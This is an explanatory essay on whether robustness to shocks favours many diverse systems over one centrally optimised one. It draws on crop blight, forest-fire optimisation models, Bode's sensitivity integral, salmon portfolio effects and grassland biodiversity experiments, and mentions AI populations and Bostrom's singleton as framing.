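# Does robustness to shocks favour many diverse systems over one centrally optimised system?

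## What robustness, diversity and central optimisation mean

Robustness is a system's capacity to keep performing a stated function through a stated range of shocks. A shock is any disturbance, external or internal, that the system was not already operating under. Ecologists, engineers and economists have long asked which arrangements make a system robust. Some writers on the future of civilisation and of artificial intelligence argue that many mutually supporting systems with different designs and goals will outlast one centrally optimised system. Others reply that only a single coordinating power can prevent the worst shocks.

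Around 1970, American growers planted hybrid maize that breeders had developed from one genotype, Texas male sterile. These hybrids covered more than 90 per cent of the country's maize area, according to *Genetic Diversity, Conservation, and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources*, and they resisted most of the common maize diseases, but not southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease. Their shared cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, made them vulnerable to it, according to *Cytoplasm affects grain weight and filled-grain ratio in indica rice*. In the epidemic of 1970–71 the maize yield fell by 15 per cent, a loss that *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application* puts at more than a billion dollars at the time. A mix of unrelated varieties would probably have yielded less in an ordinary year, because some land would have gone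 to varieties other than the best one, but in 1970 it would have lost mainly the fields that the fungus could infect.

### Robustness, efficiency, stability and resilience

*Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) gives an engineering definition of robustness, in which a property of a system is robust if it does not vary under a set of perturbations. Under this definition, anyone who uses the word formally has to name the system, the property, the perturbations and the measure of variation. Let F(s) be how well the system performs its function under shock s, and let F_min be the lowest acceptable performance. The system is robust over a range of shocks S if F(s) ≥ F_min for every s in S. The maize crop met that condition for most common diseases and failed it for one fungus, so the question of whether it was robust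 has no answer until the diseases are specified.

Efficiency is how much a system gets from the resources it uses. Alderson and Doyle class it as a special kind of robustness, robustness to scarcity, and note that a system running on minimal resources may be fragile when a component fails. A system can therefore be efficient without being robust to component failure, though the definitions allow it to be both.

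Stability is easier to confuse with robustness. The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished the two in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), which most later work on resilience goes back to. In his terms, a stable system returns quickly to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance and fluctuates little on the way. A resilient system absorbs change and persists, with the same relationships among its parts, however much its populations fluctuate. His leading example is the forest of fir, spruce and birch that the spruce budworm, an insect, periodically devastates. Outbreaks hit the fir hardest, which keeps it from crowding out the spruce and birch. The fir then grows back and feeds the next generation of budworm. The forest persists because of these enormous fluctuations in population. Thirty years of Canadian survey data on forest insects fit the same pattern. Populations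 in harsh climates fluctuated widely and withstood extremes, while those in mild climates were steadier and coped worse with a chance extreme.

Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, later called both properties resilience, which has confused readers since. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance near a single equilibrium and the speed of return to it. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it shifts into another regime, controlled by different processes. If the system is a ball in a bowl, the slope of the sides governs how fast the ball rolls back, while the width of the bowl and the lowest point of its rim determine how hard a push sends it out for good. A steep bowl can have a low rim, so a system that recovers quickly from small disturbances can still have low ecological resilience.

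Semi-arid grassland in east and south Africa is one example. Wild herds used to graze it in intense bursts, which kept deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses growing among the more productive ones. Ranchers instead kept cattle on it at a steady, moderate level. The productive grasses took over and output rose, but the land could no longer withstand drought, and woody shrubs could then suddenly take over. Ranching would still have looked like an improvement to anyone who measured only how steady production was.

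Repair has little place in either of Holling's notions. *Resilience*, a keynote lecture on social and economic systems (Schweitzer, 2026), includes it by giving resilience two dimensions: robustness, the capacity to withstand shocks, and adaptivity, the capacity to recover from them and respond to change. Holling's ecological resilience comes close to robustness alone. Schweitzer warns against trying to increase the two dimensions separately, because an organisation that can restructure easily comes under pressure to restructure constantly, which erodes its robustness. Flexibility also differs from resilience, because a system that has adapted closely to one situation is less prepared for an unforeseen shock. Many organisations have no normal state to return to, because staff, tasks and funding all change at once and the next shock arrives before recovery from the last is complete. For them,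 resilience means continuing through a recurring cycle, much as the budworm forest does.

### Robust in what, against what, and for whom

The blanks in the engineers' definition matter just as much outside engineering. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, made the question "resilience of what to what?" the starting point for any measurement, and showed with a model of lakes how much hangs on it. When a lake holds little phosphorus, its deep water stays rich in oxygen and iron compounds keep phosphorus locked in the sediment. When it holds a lot, algae bloom, sink and decay; the decay uses up the oxygen, the iron compounds release their phosphorus, and more algae grow. Clear water and turbid water can thus each sustain themselves. The resilience of the clear state depends on how much phosphorus has built up in the sediment:

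- With little in the sediment, the lake returns to clear water from any starting point, and the resilience of the clear state is infinite.
- With an intermediate amount, resilience is the distance between the clear equilibrium and the tipping point, that is, the largest pulse of phosphorus in the water that the lake can take and still clear.
- With a great deal, the lake turns turbid from any starting point, and the resilience of the clear state is zero.

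A lake can look equally clear on two dates but be close to collapse on only one of them. Calling a system resilient also doesn't mean it is good, since a turbid lake or a dictatorship can be resilient too.

A claim about robustness also needs to state the period and the area it covers. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of iron axes, which probably helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest, until so little forest was left that fallowing could no longer restore the soil. They also describe regions that survive drought because the state sends in supplies. If many regions need the same help, the state itself may not survive.

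Choosing the function is harder for some systems than for others. IRGC's *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems* (2018) observes that a physician has unambiguous signs of a healthy body, whereas an ecosystem is not a well-defined evolutionary unit and its health is more open to definition. The health of a civilisation is similarly open to definition. Its population might survive a catastrophe that destroys its institutions, or its institutions might survive while the values they were meant to serve are lost.

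Social scientists added the question of whom resilience is for. Meerow and Newell (2016), in *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?*, review criticism that talk of a resilient "system" hides the inequality within it and tends to preserve an unjust status quo. They think the concept is worth keeping, provided planners decide openly who gains and who loses. The maize epidemic shows that this question is practical as well as political, since a national shortfall of 15 per cent could include much heavier losses for growers who had planted only the susceptible hybrid.

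### Diversity of designs and diversity of goals

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how different disciplines use the word "diversity" and found three properties behind it, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the system is spread across them, and disparity is how much the types differ from one another.

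Leaving out variety, balance or disparity gives wrong answers. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, but they make a less diverse community. An electricity system that takes 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources. The usual way to measure balance is to square each type's share and add up the squares; American regulators use the same sum to measure market concentration. The sum is 0.815 for the first electricity system, if the other two sources split the remaining tenth evenly, and 0.333 for the second. Dividing one by the sum gives the effective number of sources, which is about 1.2 for the first system and 3 for the second. Disparity is harder to measure, because somebody must first decide which differences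 count. The maize hybrids of 1970 could differ in any number of traits and still be one type in their vulnerability to the blight. Stirling therefore doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely correct way.

Diversity also has drawbacks. Deliberate diversification means including options that one would otherwise rank lower, and Stirling adds that it also means losing standardisation, economies of scale and sometimes clear accountability. How much of this to accept depends on how one judges the options' performance and the differences between them, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

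The argument about civilisations and AI also needs a distinction between different designs and different goals. Coal, nuclear and wind power are different designs that serve one goal, the supply of electricity. Two copies of the same computer program working for opposing parties in a lawsuit have one design and two goals. The two kinds of diversity protect against different failures. A range of designs helps when one method fails, but it does not help when the goal they all serve is a mistake, even if every design works.

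### One design, one decision-maker, one set of values

Central optimisation means that one decision-maker chooses the whole arrangement to score best on one objective. Schweitzer's example is the social planner, a government or central authority that designs a system to maximise some measure of performance, such as income per head or the level of cooperation in society. The definition does not specify the objective. A planner might maximise output in a normal year, or average output across good years and terrible ones, and could plant maize very differently depending on which it chose.

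The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. A singleton need not optimise everything centrally, since it might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave its diverse inhabitants alone. Conversely, a company that plans all its production in detail practises central optimisation without being a singleton. Pluralists instead favour a pluralistic arrangement, meaning several systems with different designs or goals, none of which can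 overrule all the others.

Writers on both sides tend to confuse three kinds of unity: a single design, a single decision-maker and a shared set of values. Each can exist without the others. The maize crop had one design but no single decision-maker, because a great many growers preferred the same good product. A state that plans its electricity supply has one decision-maker and can still order several designs. Rival firms that all pursue profit share a value, though none commands the others. A world republic whose citizens disagree about nearly everything would have one highest authority and many sets of values. In AI, thousands of copies of one model working for competing owners would have one design, many decision-makers and perhaps many goals.

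If all advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count them together as an "agency" in a broad sense, and so as a singleton. For questions of robustness, it is better to distinguish such cultures from a single central decision-maker, because they may still build different things and none of them can impose its errors on the others.

### The pluralist argument

With the terms fixed, the case for many diverse systems comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

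1. Optimised systems are brittle. Whoever tunes a system to expected conditions strips out reserves and alternatives that add nothing to its score, and it fails badly under shocks that the objective left out.
2. Diverse systems fail differently, so a shock that disables some of them leaves others working.
3. Where the systems support one another, the survivors can restore those that the shock has damaged.
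4. Differing goals guard against a mistaken goal, because no single error of purpose then directs everything.
5. No central system, however well designed, can supply the same protection.

Therefore a civilisation, or a population of AI systems, survives shocks best as a pluralistic arrangement.

A central planner could accept the first three premises without giving up any power. A ministry of agriculture, for example, might conclude from 1970 that it should order a mixed planting and keep a store of seed. These premises support diversity of design but don't establish who should choose it. The step from diversity to pluralism depends on the last two premises. The fourth is about purposes, so it is only indirectly supported or challenged by evidence from forests and power stations, where the function is given or the observer picks it. The fifth is the hardest to establish because it is a claim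 about every possible central system, including one that sets out to be diverse inside.

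## Why a system tuned to expected conditions can break under unexpected ones

The pluralist argument starts from the premise that optimised systems are brittle. The best-known model of how this could happen comes from the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle. In *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), they studied systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to perform well despite known hazards. They argued that these systems handle those hazards very well but are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated changes.

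### The forest and the sparks

The model is a square grid on which each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site. Nothing burns if the site is empty, but if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through a chain of neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

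In a forest that nobody designs, trees grow at random sites. At low densities they form small, separate clumps, so a fire burns almost nothing and each extra tree adds to the yield. At a critical density, about 59 per cent on a large square grid, the clumps join into one that spans the forest. If this clump covers a share P of the grid, the spark hits it with probability P and burns an area P, so the expected loss is P². Beyond the critical density, the loss grows faster than the planted area, and a fully planted forest burns down completely. The random forest can therefore yield at most about 59 per cent.

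Carlson and Doyle then let a designer place the trees. In a letter on the same model, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they used a grid of 32 by 32 sites and a known distribution of sparks, most of which fall near one corner. Their procedure starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, each at the site that gives the highest expected yield. This produces compact patches of trees separated by empty strips, which act as firebreaks. The forest can grow past the critical density and still yield more than 90 per cent. As the grid gets larger, the best yield approaches 100 per cent.

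Firebreaks take up land, so the designer puts many where sparks are common and few where they are rare, which leaves the forest vulnerable to sparks in unlikely places. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model and found that the best area for a patch is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local density of sparks. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the patches are a hundred times larger. As a result, most fires are small but a few are enormous. Fire sizes follow a power law, so very large fires are much more frequent than they would be under a normal distribution, even if the designer knows exactly where sparks tend to fall.

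If the sparks start to fall elsewhere, enormous fires are no longer rare. If one half of a forest gets a thousand times as many sparks as the other, and each patch in this busy half covers 0.1 per cent of the forest, the rule gives patches of 10 per cent in the quiet half. The average fire then burns 0.11 per cent of the forest. If the sparks instead fall evenly over both halves, the average fire burns about 5 per cent, some 46 times as much. Carlson and Doyle also found that when sparks fall evenly on a forest laid out for a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, large fires become more frequent than small ones. Their forest is also sensitive to mistakes, since a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. In the random forest, by contrast, fires have the same distribution of sizes wherever the sparks fall, and moving a few trees makes no difference.

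A tuned system can be brittle and still outperform an untuned one when conditions change. In the example with two halves, about 95 per cent of the tuned forest is still standing after the sparks have moved. That is far short of its expected performance, but the random forest never does better than 59 per cent. If the designer had expected even fewer sparks in the quiet half, a single patch might have covered most of that half, and the tuned forest could have done worse than the random one. The model therefore supports the claim that tuning creates new sensitivities, but not that an untuned system copes better with every surprise.

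Carlson and Doyle themselves call the model "at best remotely connected with forest management". Newman and colleagues add that real forest fires have a much heavier tail, with the share of fires above a given size s falling roughly as s^(−1/2), compared with s^(−3/2) in the model. *Re-inventing Willis* argues that Carlson and Doyle get a power law out of their more general model only because they put other power laws in. These objections don't affect the result that matters for the pluralist premise, because the sensitivity to a change in where sparks fall follows simply from spacing the firebreaks unevenly.

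It is harder to establish whether real systems are brittle for the same reason. Carlson and Doyle point to computer networks, which can lose a router with little trouble but are extremely sensitive to software bugs, and to power grids, which withstand most disturbances but occasionally suffer multibillion-dollar failures that begin with something small. These examples fit the pattern, but Carlson and Doyle concede that it is difficult to say how much of it comes from design.

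### Bode's integral

For one class of systems, control engineers can prove that improvement in one place causes deterioration in another. A feedback system, such as an autopilot, measures its own error and corrects for it. Feedback multiplies a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω by a factor |S(ω)|, called the sensitivity. A factor below 1 means that feedback suppresses the disturbance, and a factor above 1 means that feedback makes it worse. In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, for a system that is stable before anyone adds feedback,

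∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, and the two areas cancel exactly. A controller that cuts disturbances tenfold over one band of frequencies has to amplify them tenfold over another band of the same width, or by about a quarter over a band ten times as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

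*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who moves dirt around but never gets rid of any. The dirt stands for the amplification of disturbances. In theory, the designer could spread this amplification so thinly over the high frequencies that nobody would notice it, but Stein argues that real hardware behaves predictably only up to some limited frequency, so nearly all the amplification has to fit below that limit.

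Systems that are unstable without feedback are worse off, because the integral is positive and they must amplify disturbances more than they suppress them. Stein's example is balancing a broomstick on one's hand. A short stick topples faster than a long one, and human reactions are good only up to about 10 to 15 radians per second. If the limit is 12, Stein's formula implies that someone balancing a metre-long stick must amplify disturbances by a factor of at least 2.3 at some frequency in that range. For a 25-centimetre stick the factor is above 5, and small errors are enough to make the stick fall. The same mathematics applies to Saab's Gripen fighter, an unstable aircraft that crashed on landing in an early test flight in 1989.

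The theorem applies only to linear systems, in which twice the disturbance produces twice the response, and only if the system's rules do not change over time. The response must also die away fast enough at high frequencies, meaning that the loop has at least two more poles than zeros. In *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) work through a linear loop, (s + 1)/s², with only one more pole than zeros. Its integral is −π/2 rather than zero, so feedback suppresses more than it amplifies. They show that the integral generally depends on how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

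Bode's result doesn't imply that a society which protects itself against one kind of shock must become more exposed to another. The integral adds up amplification over frequencies, and amplification does no harm at a frequency where no disturbance arrives. Frequencies also aren't kinds of shock. A country that builds a second granary loses less in a drought, and no theorem implies that it must lose more in an earthquake. A weaker objection to applying the result to societies is that they are neither linear nor fixed in their rules. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) uses information theory to generalise Bode's formula to non-linear systems, and the generalisation reduces to the original formula in the linear case.

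The constraint also applies to every controller for a given system, regardless of the controller's design, so even if a similar constraint held for societies, it would not be a reason to prefer many decision-makers to one.

### Decay behind protection

Carlson and Doyle's forest is brittle from the start. In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) describes how a system can become brittle over time. The more strongly a system protects itself against the failure of its parts, the more those parts tend to decay, which Frank calls the paradox of robustness.

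The body, for example, has several safeguards against tumours, including brakes on cell division and a programme that makes damaged cells kill themselves. Suppose that evolution adds another. A mutation that weakens an older safeguard now does less harm, so natural selection removes it less effectively, and the older safeguards deteriorate over many generations. The body then depends on the new safeguard, and would be worse protected without it than before it evolved.

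Frank thinks the logic is so simple that it must be true, but admits that compelling examples are hard to find in biology because the steps are hard to observe. The best example Frank found is data storage. Hard drives used to be expensive, partly because each one had to be reliable. Engineers then began to spread partly redundant data over arrays of cheap drives, with a controller that could use the other drives to restore a failed drive's data to its replacement. Since a single drive failure no longer mattered much, designers bought drives that failed more often.

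That was a sensible way to save money, and the arrays are reliable. The decay becomes dangerous only when the protection fails, because the parts behind it are worse than they used to be. Engineers can throw out a design and start again, but evolution usually can't. Frank suspects that human institutions, which mostly change by small steps, behave more like evolution, but gives no examples. If that is right, pluralists should worry as well as planners, because systems that can count on their neighbours to restore them have less reason to keep reserves of their own.

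Schweitzer makes a broader claim, called the "tragedy of the social planner", that desirable states of society tend to be unstable and bad ones stable. The planner at first succeeds in reducing inequality or increasing cooperation. Then a shock, such as an administrative scandal or a jump in the oil price, makes the carefully designed state of affairs quickly collapse. The failed state or corrupt administration that replaces it performs worse and is much harder to dislodge.

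Schweitzer offers this as a highly abstract pattern, and the evidence for it is mainly two cases. One is an open-source software project that he and his colleagues studied over ten years. As the project grew, a single manager came to handle its coordination. Every measure of performance rose while robustness fell. Internal conflicts then led to the manager's removal, which threatened the whole project. It recovered with a more balanced structure, but its performance was somewhat below its peak. The other is the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, which reduced its safety margins and fallback structures to improve its figures before a planned stock-market flotation. Performance improved, but the system later broke down. Schweitzer cites estimates that rebuilding the lost resilience may take more than a decade.

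The railway illustrates the pluralist premise, because managers removed reserves that added nothing to the score. In interviews, managers called such strategies rational, since their pay depended on performance, not resilience. But two breakdowns can't show that good states are unstable in general. Showing that would also require counting the well-run organisations that lasted and the badly run ones that collapsed.

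### Planning for a whole set of shocks

The main reply to this argument is that optimisation isn't at fault, because the railway's managers were optimising for a bad measure and the forest's designer planned for the wrong sparks. A better objective might remove the brittleness while keeping the planner in charge.

Newman and colleagues make this reply within the forest model. Their risk-averse designer maximises the average of (1 − s)^α / α, where s is the share of the forest that burns. Setting α = 1 maximises the mean yield, and lower values of α give more weight to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the mean yield is 0.904 for α = 1, 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5, so even the most cautious of these designs gives up less than 2 per cent of the yield. For any α below zero, the probability of losing the entire forest vanishes. Newman and colleagues conjecture that the smaller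 patches in the risk-averse designs would also limit the damage from faulty firebreaks and from sparks in unexpected places, but they warn that caution could reduce yield more in other models.

Robust optimisation goes further and gives up the single distribution altogether. An ordinary optimiser picks the design x that maximises expected yield, E_P[Y(x)], under one distribution P. A robust optimiser names a whole set U of distributions and picks the x for which the lowest value of E_P[Y(x)] over that set is as high as possible. In the forest with two halves, a designer who allows for sparks anywhere makes all the patches the same size, so that it no longer matters where the spark lands. Newman and colleagues' formulas give the following losses, counting both burnt trees and land under firebreaks:

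| Design | Sparks as expected | Sparks spread evenly | All sparks in the quiet half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected sparks | 0.33% | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| Equal patches | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.48% |

The insurance costs 0.15 percentage points in normal times, which is very little for what it buys.

*Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (Labarre, Loustau and colleagues, 2026) applies robust optimisation to a simulation of the Landes de Gascogne, a vast pine plantation in south-western France where fires burned more than 60,000 hectares in 2022. The study estimates an expected result and a bad one for each of twelve ways of managing pine or oak, then combines these into scenarios in which all, some or none of the options turn out badly. The optimiser divides the land to minimise the largest regret in any scenario, where regret is the shortfall from what the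 best option would have achieved. For example, if pine does best without fire and oak does best with it, planting only pine scores 100 per cent in one scenario and zero in the other, while planting half of each guarantees 50 per cent in both, so a single planner with this single objective would choose the mixture.

The simulations showed the same pattern. At the site with the greatest fire risk, under a high-emissions climate late in the century, the best plan for timber without fire used only pine. With fire in the model, the plan added a type of oak stand that yielded little timber but suffered no fire damage. This plan guaranteed a timber result at least 60 per cent of the way from the worst attainable to the best. For carbon storage, the best guarantee was only 20 per cent, so no mixture of the available options gave much protection. Labarre and colleagues acknowledge that the planner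 gives up higher returns to get these guarantees.

So the reply works only against shocks that the planner has included in the set. Labarre and colleagues set their bad case at one standard deviation from the expected result and simulated one fire in each thirty-year period. They note that drought and pests interact with fire, for example when bark beetles attack burnt stands and make later fires worse, but they optimised only for fire. Even the forest of equal patches is safe only against a single spark, and only while its firebreaks hold. A planner can always add shocks to the set, but each addition either lowers the guaranteed result or leaves it unchanged, and no result could be guaranteed against every conceivable shock.

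A planner may also be unable to tell how robust the system already is. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for networks near their percolation threshold, the counterpart of the random forest's critical density. Small errors matter most near this threshold, yet uncertainty about a network's robustness grows at least as fast as 1/Δ⁴ as its distance from the threshold, Δ, shrinks. Halving that distance multiplies the lower bound by sixteen, and more cautious statistics don't help.

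The premise that optimised systems are brittle holds in a narrower but still substantial form. Even cautious optimisation gives up normal performance only to protect against the shocks included in it. A mixture might protect against some of the others by accident, as oak planted to reduce fire risk might also survive a pine disease, but that depends on what is in the mixture. Labarre and colleagues found that adding options was not enough, and that the options also had to differ in how well they reduced the risk.

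## How differing responses to the same shock protect the whole

Making the systems in a mixture respond differently to shocks often helps more than adding systems, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose n systems do the same job and each one's output varies from year to year with variance s². Let r be the correlation between the outputs of any two systems. It is 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if their ups and downs are unrelated, and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly.

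### The variance of an average

The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances, each s², and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each rs². Taking the average instead of the total divides this by n²:

Var(average) = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the number of systems grows, but the r after it does not. The table gives the variance of the average as a percentage of the variance of a single system.

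| Correlation r | 2 systems | 10 systems | 100 systems | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 19 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 37 | 30.7 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 82 | 80.2 | 80 |

The average output of ten unrelated systems has a tenth of the variance of one system's output. With a correlation of only 0.3 between the systems, the figure is 37 per cent, which makes the ten about as steady as 2.7 unrelated ones. Adding more systems at that correlation can never bring the figure below 30 per cent. Going from ten systems to a hundred reduces it by about 6 percentage points, whereas lowering the correlation among the original ten from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces it by 18.

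Negative correlation is better still. Two systems with r = −1 cancel out each other's fluctuations completely, but ten systems can't all be opposites of one another, and their average correlation can't go below −1/9.

Investors distinguish unsystematic risk, which diversification can remove, from systematic risk, which it cannot. In *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*, Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues give widespread natural disasters and large shifts in ocean climate as examples of systematic risk for fisheries.

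### Averaging, response diversity and replacement

The formula takes r as given, but the source of a low correlation matters. Ten distant fields of the same maize variety have a low correlation if the main danger is hail, because a hailstorm hits one field and misses the rest. Chance and distance alone protect the fields, so the crops need not differ. Ecologists call this averaging the portfolio effect, though many use the term for any case in which a group is steadier than its members.

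Distance was little help in 1970, when the blight could infect every field of susceptible maize. Systems that all face the same shock need response diversity, which means that those doing the same job react differently to it. *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity* (Kunze, 2025) distinguishes this from functional diversity, which concerns the roles that species can play. Bees and earthworms have different roles, so earthworms cannot pollinate an orchard if the bees die. But if the orchard has two species of bee that tolerate different temperatures, one might survive a heatwave that kills the other and continue pollinating.

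Replacement adds further protection, because the systems that cope with the shock also take over the work of those that fail. Suppose that a field of one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and that a field of another grass does the reverse. Half a field of each yields 6 tonnes in both years through response diversity alone. With replacement, the yield could approach 10 tonnes every year, but only if the thriving grass has enough room and time to spread over the ground that the other loses.

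The ecologists Yachi and Loreau combined response diversity and replacement in their 1999 insurance hypothesis. It says that biodiversity stabilises an ecosystem when several species do the same job but respond differently to environmental change, so that some can compensate for the loss of others. Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) write in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* that the original theory assumed a closed system in an environment that fluctuates around a constant mean. Later ecologists extended it to lasting changes, such as a warming climate, and to places that new species can enter. The extension matters for the pluralist argument because many of the shocks that worry pluralists would not quickly reverse.

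### The sockeye of Bristol Bay

Several hundred distinct populations of sockeye salmon spawn in the rivers and lakes that drain into Bristol Bay in Alaska. Each fish returns to its birthplace, so the populations have adapted to different waters. According to Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity*, males from deep lakes grow large humps to attract females, while males from shallow streams are shaped like torpedoes because a hump would stick out of the water and attract bears. Some fish spend one year in fresh water before going to sea and others two, and they return at different times, so a dry summer or a bad year in one part of the ocean doesn't affect them all equally.

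Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, used five decades of records to estimate that the bay's annual returns are 2.2 times less variable than they would be with one homogeneous population. Managers can expect to close the fishery for lack of fish about once in 25 years, instead of once every two or three. If 2.2 is a ratio of standard deviations, the variance is about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. With hundreds of populations, the term (1 − r)/n is close to zero, so the average correlation under the formula would be roughly 0.2. This is a crude estimate, because the populations differ in size and variability. The returns for a homogeneous population are also calculated, not observed.

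Comparisons with other rivers suggest what happens when that diversity is missing. Griffiths and colleagues scored salmon runs from California to Alaska between 1985 and 2005 by dividing total run size by its standard deviation. Runs of Chinook salmon in Alaska scored about 2.5 times as high as those in the rest of the western United States. In the Snake River, a tributary of the Columbia, 87 per cent of the variance came from positive covariance between stocks, which tended to "boom and bust in unison". Carlson and Satterthwaite, in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, found some buffering within the river basins of California's Central Valley, but none across the valley as a whole.

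Scores were lower where people had built more dams and altered more of the land, which fits the view that development makes salmon populations more alike. But northern rivers differ from southern ones in other ways too, and several of the Alaskan runs consisted of only one or a few recorded stocks, which were individually steady. A low correlation makes a group fluctuate less relative to its members, but the group may still be unsteady if its members fluctuate wildly. The sockeye of Canada's Fraser River were among the riskiest runs that Griffiths and colleagues examined, even though covariance contributed less than 5 per cent of their variance.

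A shared cause can also undo part of the protection, as it did in a lagoon fishery in Colombia. In *The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery*, Vargas, Restrepo and Diaz (2022) studied the fishery's catch records from 2002 to 2018. They divided the actual variance of the catch by the variance it would have if all species rose and fell together. For equally variable species, this ratio equals the bracket in the formula, (1 − r)/n + r. It was 0.41 for the total catch but only 0.17 for the catch per fishing trip. The species responded differently to changes in the water's saltiness, but when the fishers made fewer trips, they caught less of everything.

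### Experiments in grassland

Ecologists can test the effect of diversity directly in grassland experiments, because they choose how many species to sow, whereas salmon records can't show what would have happened with fewer populations. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) describes the best-known of these experiments, which used 168 plots at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, each nine metres square. The researchers sowed each plot with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, picked at random from a list of 18 perennials, and weeded out other plants three or four times a year. Every August for ten years, they clipped and weighed strips of vegetation. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over that time.

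The study measured stability as the mean weight of the vegetation divided by its standard deviation over time. Plots with 16 species were about 70 per cent more stable than plots with one, but individual species were less stable in plots with more species.

Tilman and colleagues traced the extra stability to averaging across species and to higher yield. Averaging helped because the variance of a species' biomass rose with its mean to the power of 1.6, so a species with half the biomass had only about a third of the variance. Two species that fluctuated independently and split the biomass equally would therefore have about two thirds of the variance of one species that had it all, and sixteen would have about a fifth. Higher yield helped because it raised the mean relative to the fluctuations. In the last five years, the plots with the most species carried on average 180 per cent more biomass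 than the single-species plots.

Competition theory had also suggested that species would make up for one another's losses more in plots with more species. If so, the total covariance between species should have fallen as the number of species rose, but it did not. Cedar Creek is thus good evidence that mixtures are steadier, but it gives little support to the idea that they are steadier because species make up for one another's losses. *A systematic review of ecological attributes that confer resilience to climate change* describes a laboratory test on microbes that gives this idea some support. Biomass and density were more consistent when each functional group, a set of species with the same role, contained more species.

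Data from 46 grassland experiments, pooled in 2015, give a more direct measure of robustness to severe shocks than year-to-year steadiness does. During unusually wet or dry periods, productivity changed by about 50 per cent in communities with one or two species, but by only about 25 per cent in those with 16 to 32 species. This advantage held whether the events were moderate or extreme, brief or prolonged. Diversity had no detectable effect on recovery. A year after the event, productivity had often returned to normal or overshot it in both species-poor and species-rich communities.

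This result supports the second premise of the pluralist argument, that a diverse set of systems fails less completely. It neither supports nor refutes the third, that survivors restore what the shock has damaged, because if most plots recover within a year anyway, diversity can do little to speed up recovery.

### When diversity helps and when it doesn't

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship*, Rodrigues, Rissanen and colleagues (2025) found that more diverse communities were more stable in several groups of organisms, though the reasons differed between groups. Wild communities may nevertheless have less response diversity than the experiments suggest. In *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities*, Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026) compiled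 records of 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles worldwide. Species in these communities rose and fell together more than theory would predict if they were only weakly related, because shared responses to the environment outweighed compensation. In the formula, r tends to be above zero, as it often is in separately built human systems.

The kind of shock matters as well. Ajowele, Darst and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Community Properties Drive Ecosystem Resistance and Resilience to Extreme Climate Events*, analysed nearly 40 years of data from three American prairie sites where nobody had controlled the mix of species. In severe droughts, plots with more species, which Stirling's definition of diversity calls variety, lost less of their productivity. After droughts, unfertilised plots recovered better if their species were more evenly represented, which Stirling calls balance.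 In extremely wet years, the number of species made no difference, and plots held steadier if they had less balance, that is, if their long-term dominant species had a larger share. The effects were small, however, and a statistical model that combined them explained very little of the variation between plots.

Sasaki, Hoss and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands*, combined 51 experiments in grassland and 24 in forest. Diversity raised productivity most during long dry spells in the more arid grasslands, where species used different resources or helped one another. In less arid grasslands, drought instead increased the contribution of a few productive species. Sasaki and colleagues found no comparable pattern in forests, but they had fewer forest experiments, and trees may take years to show drought's effects.

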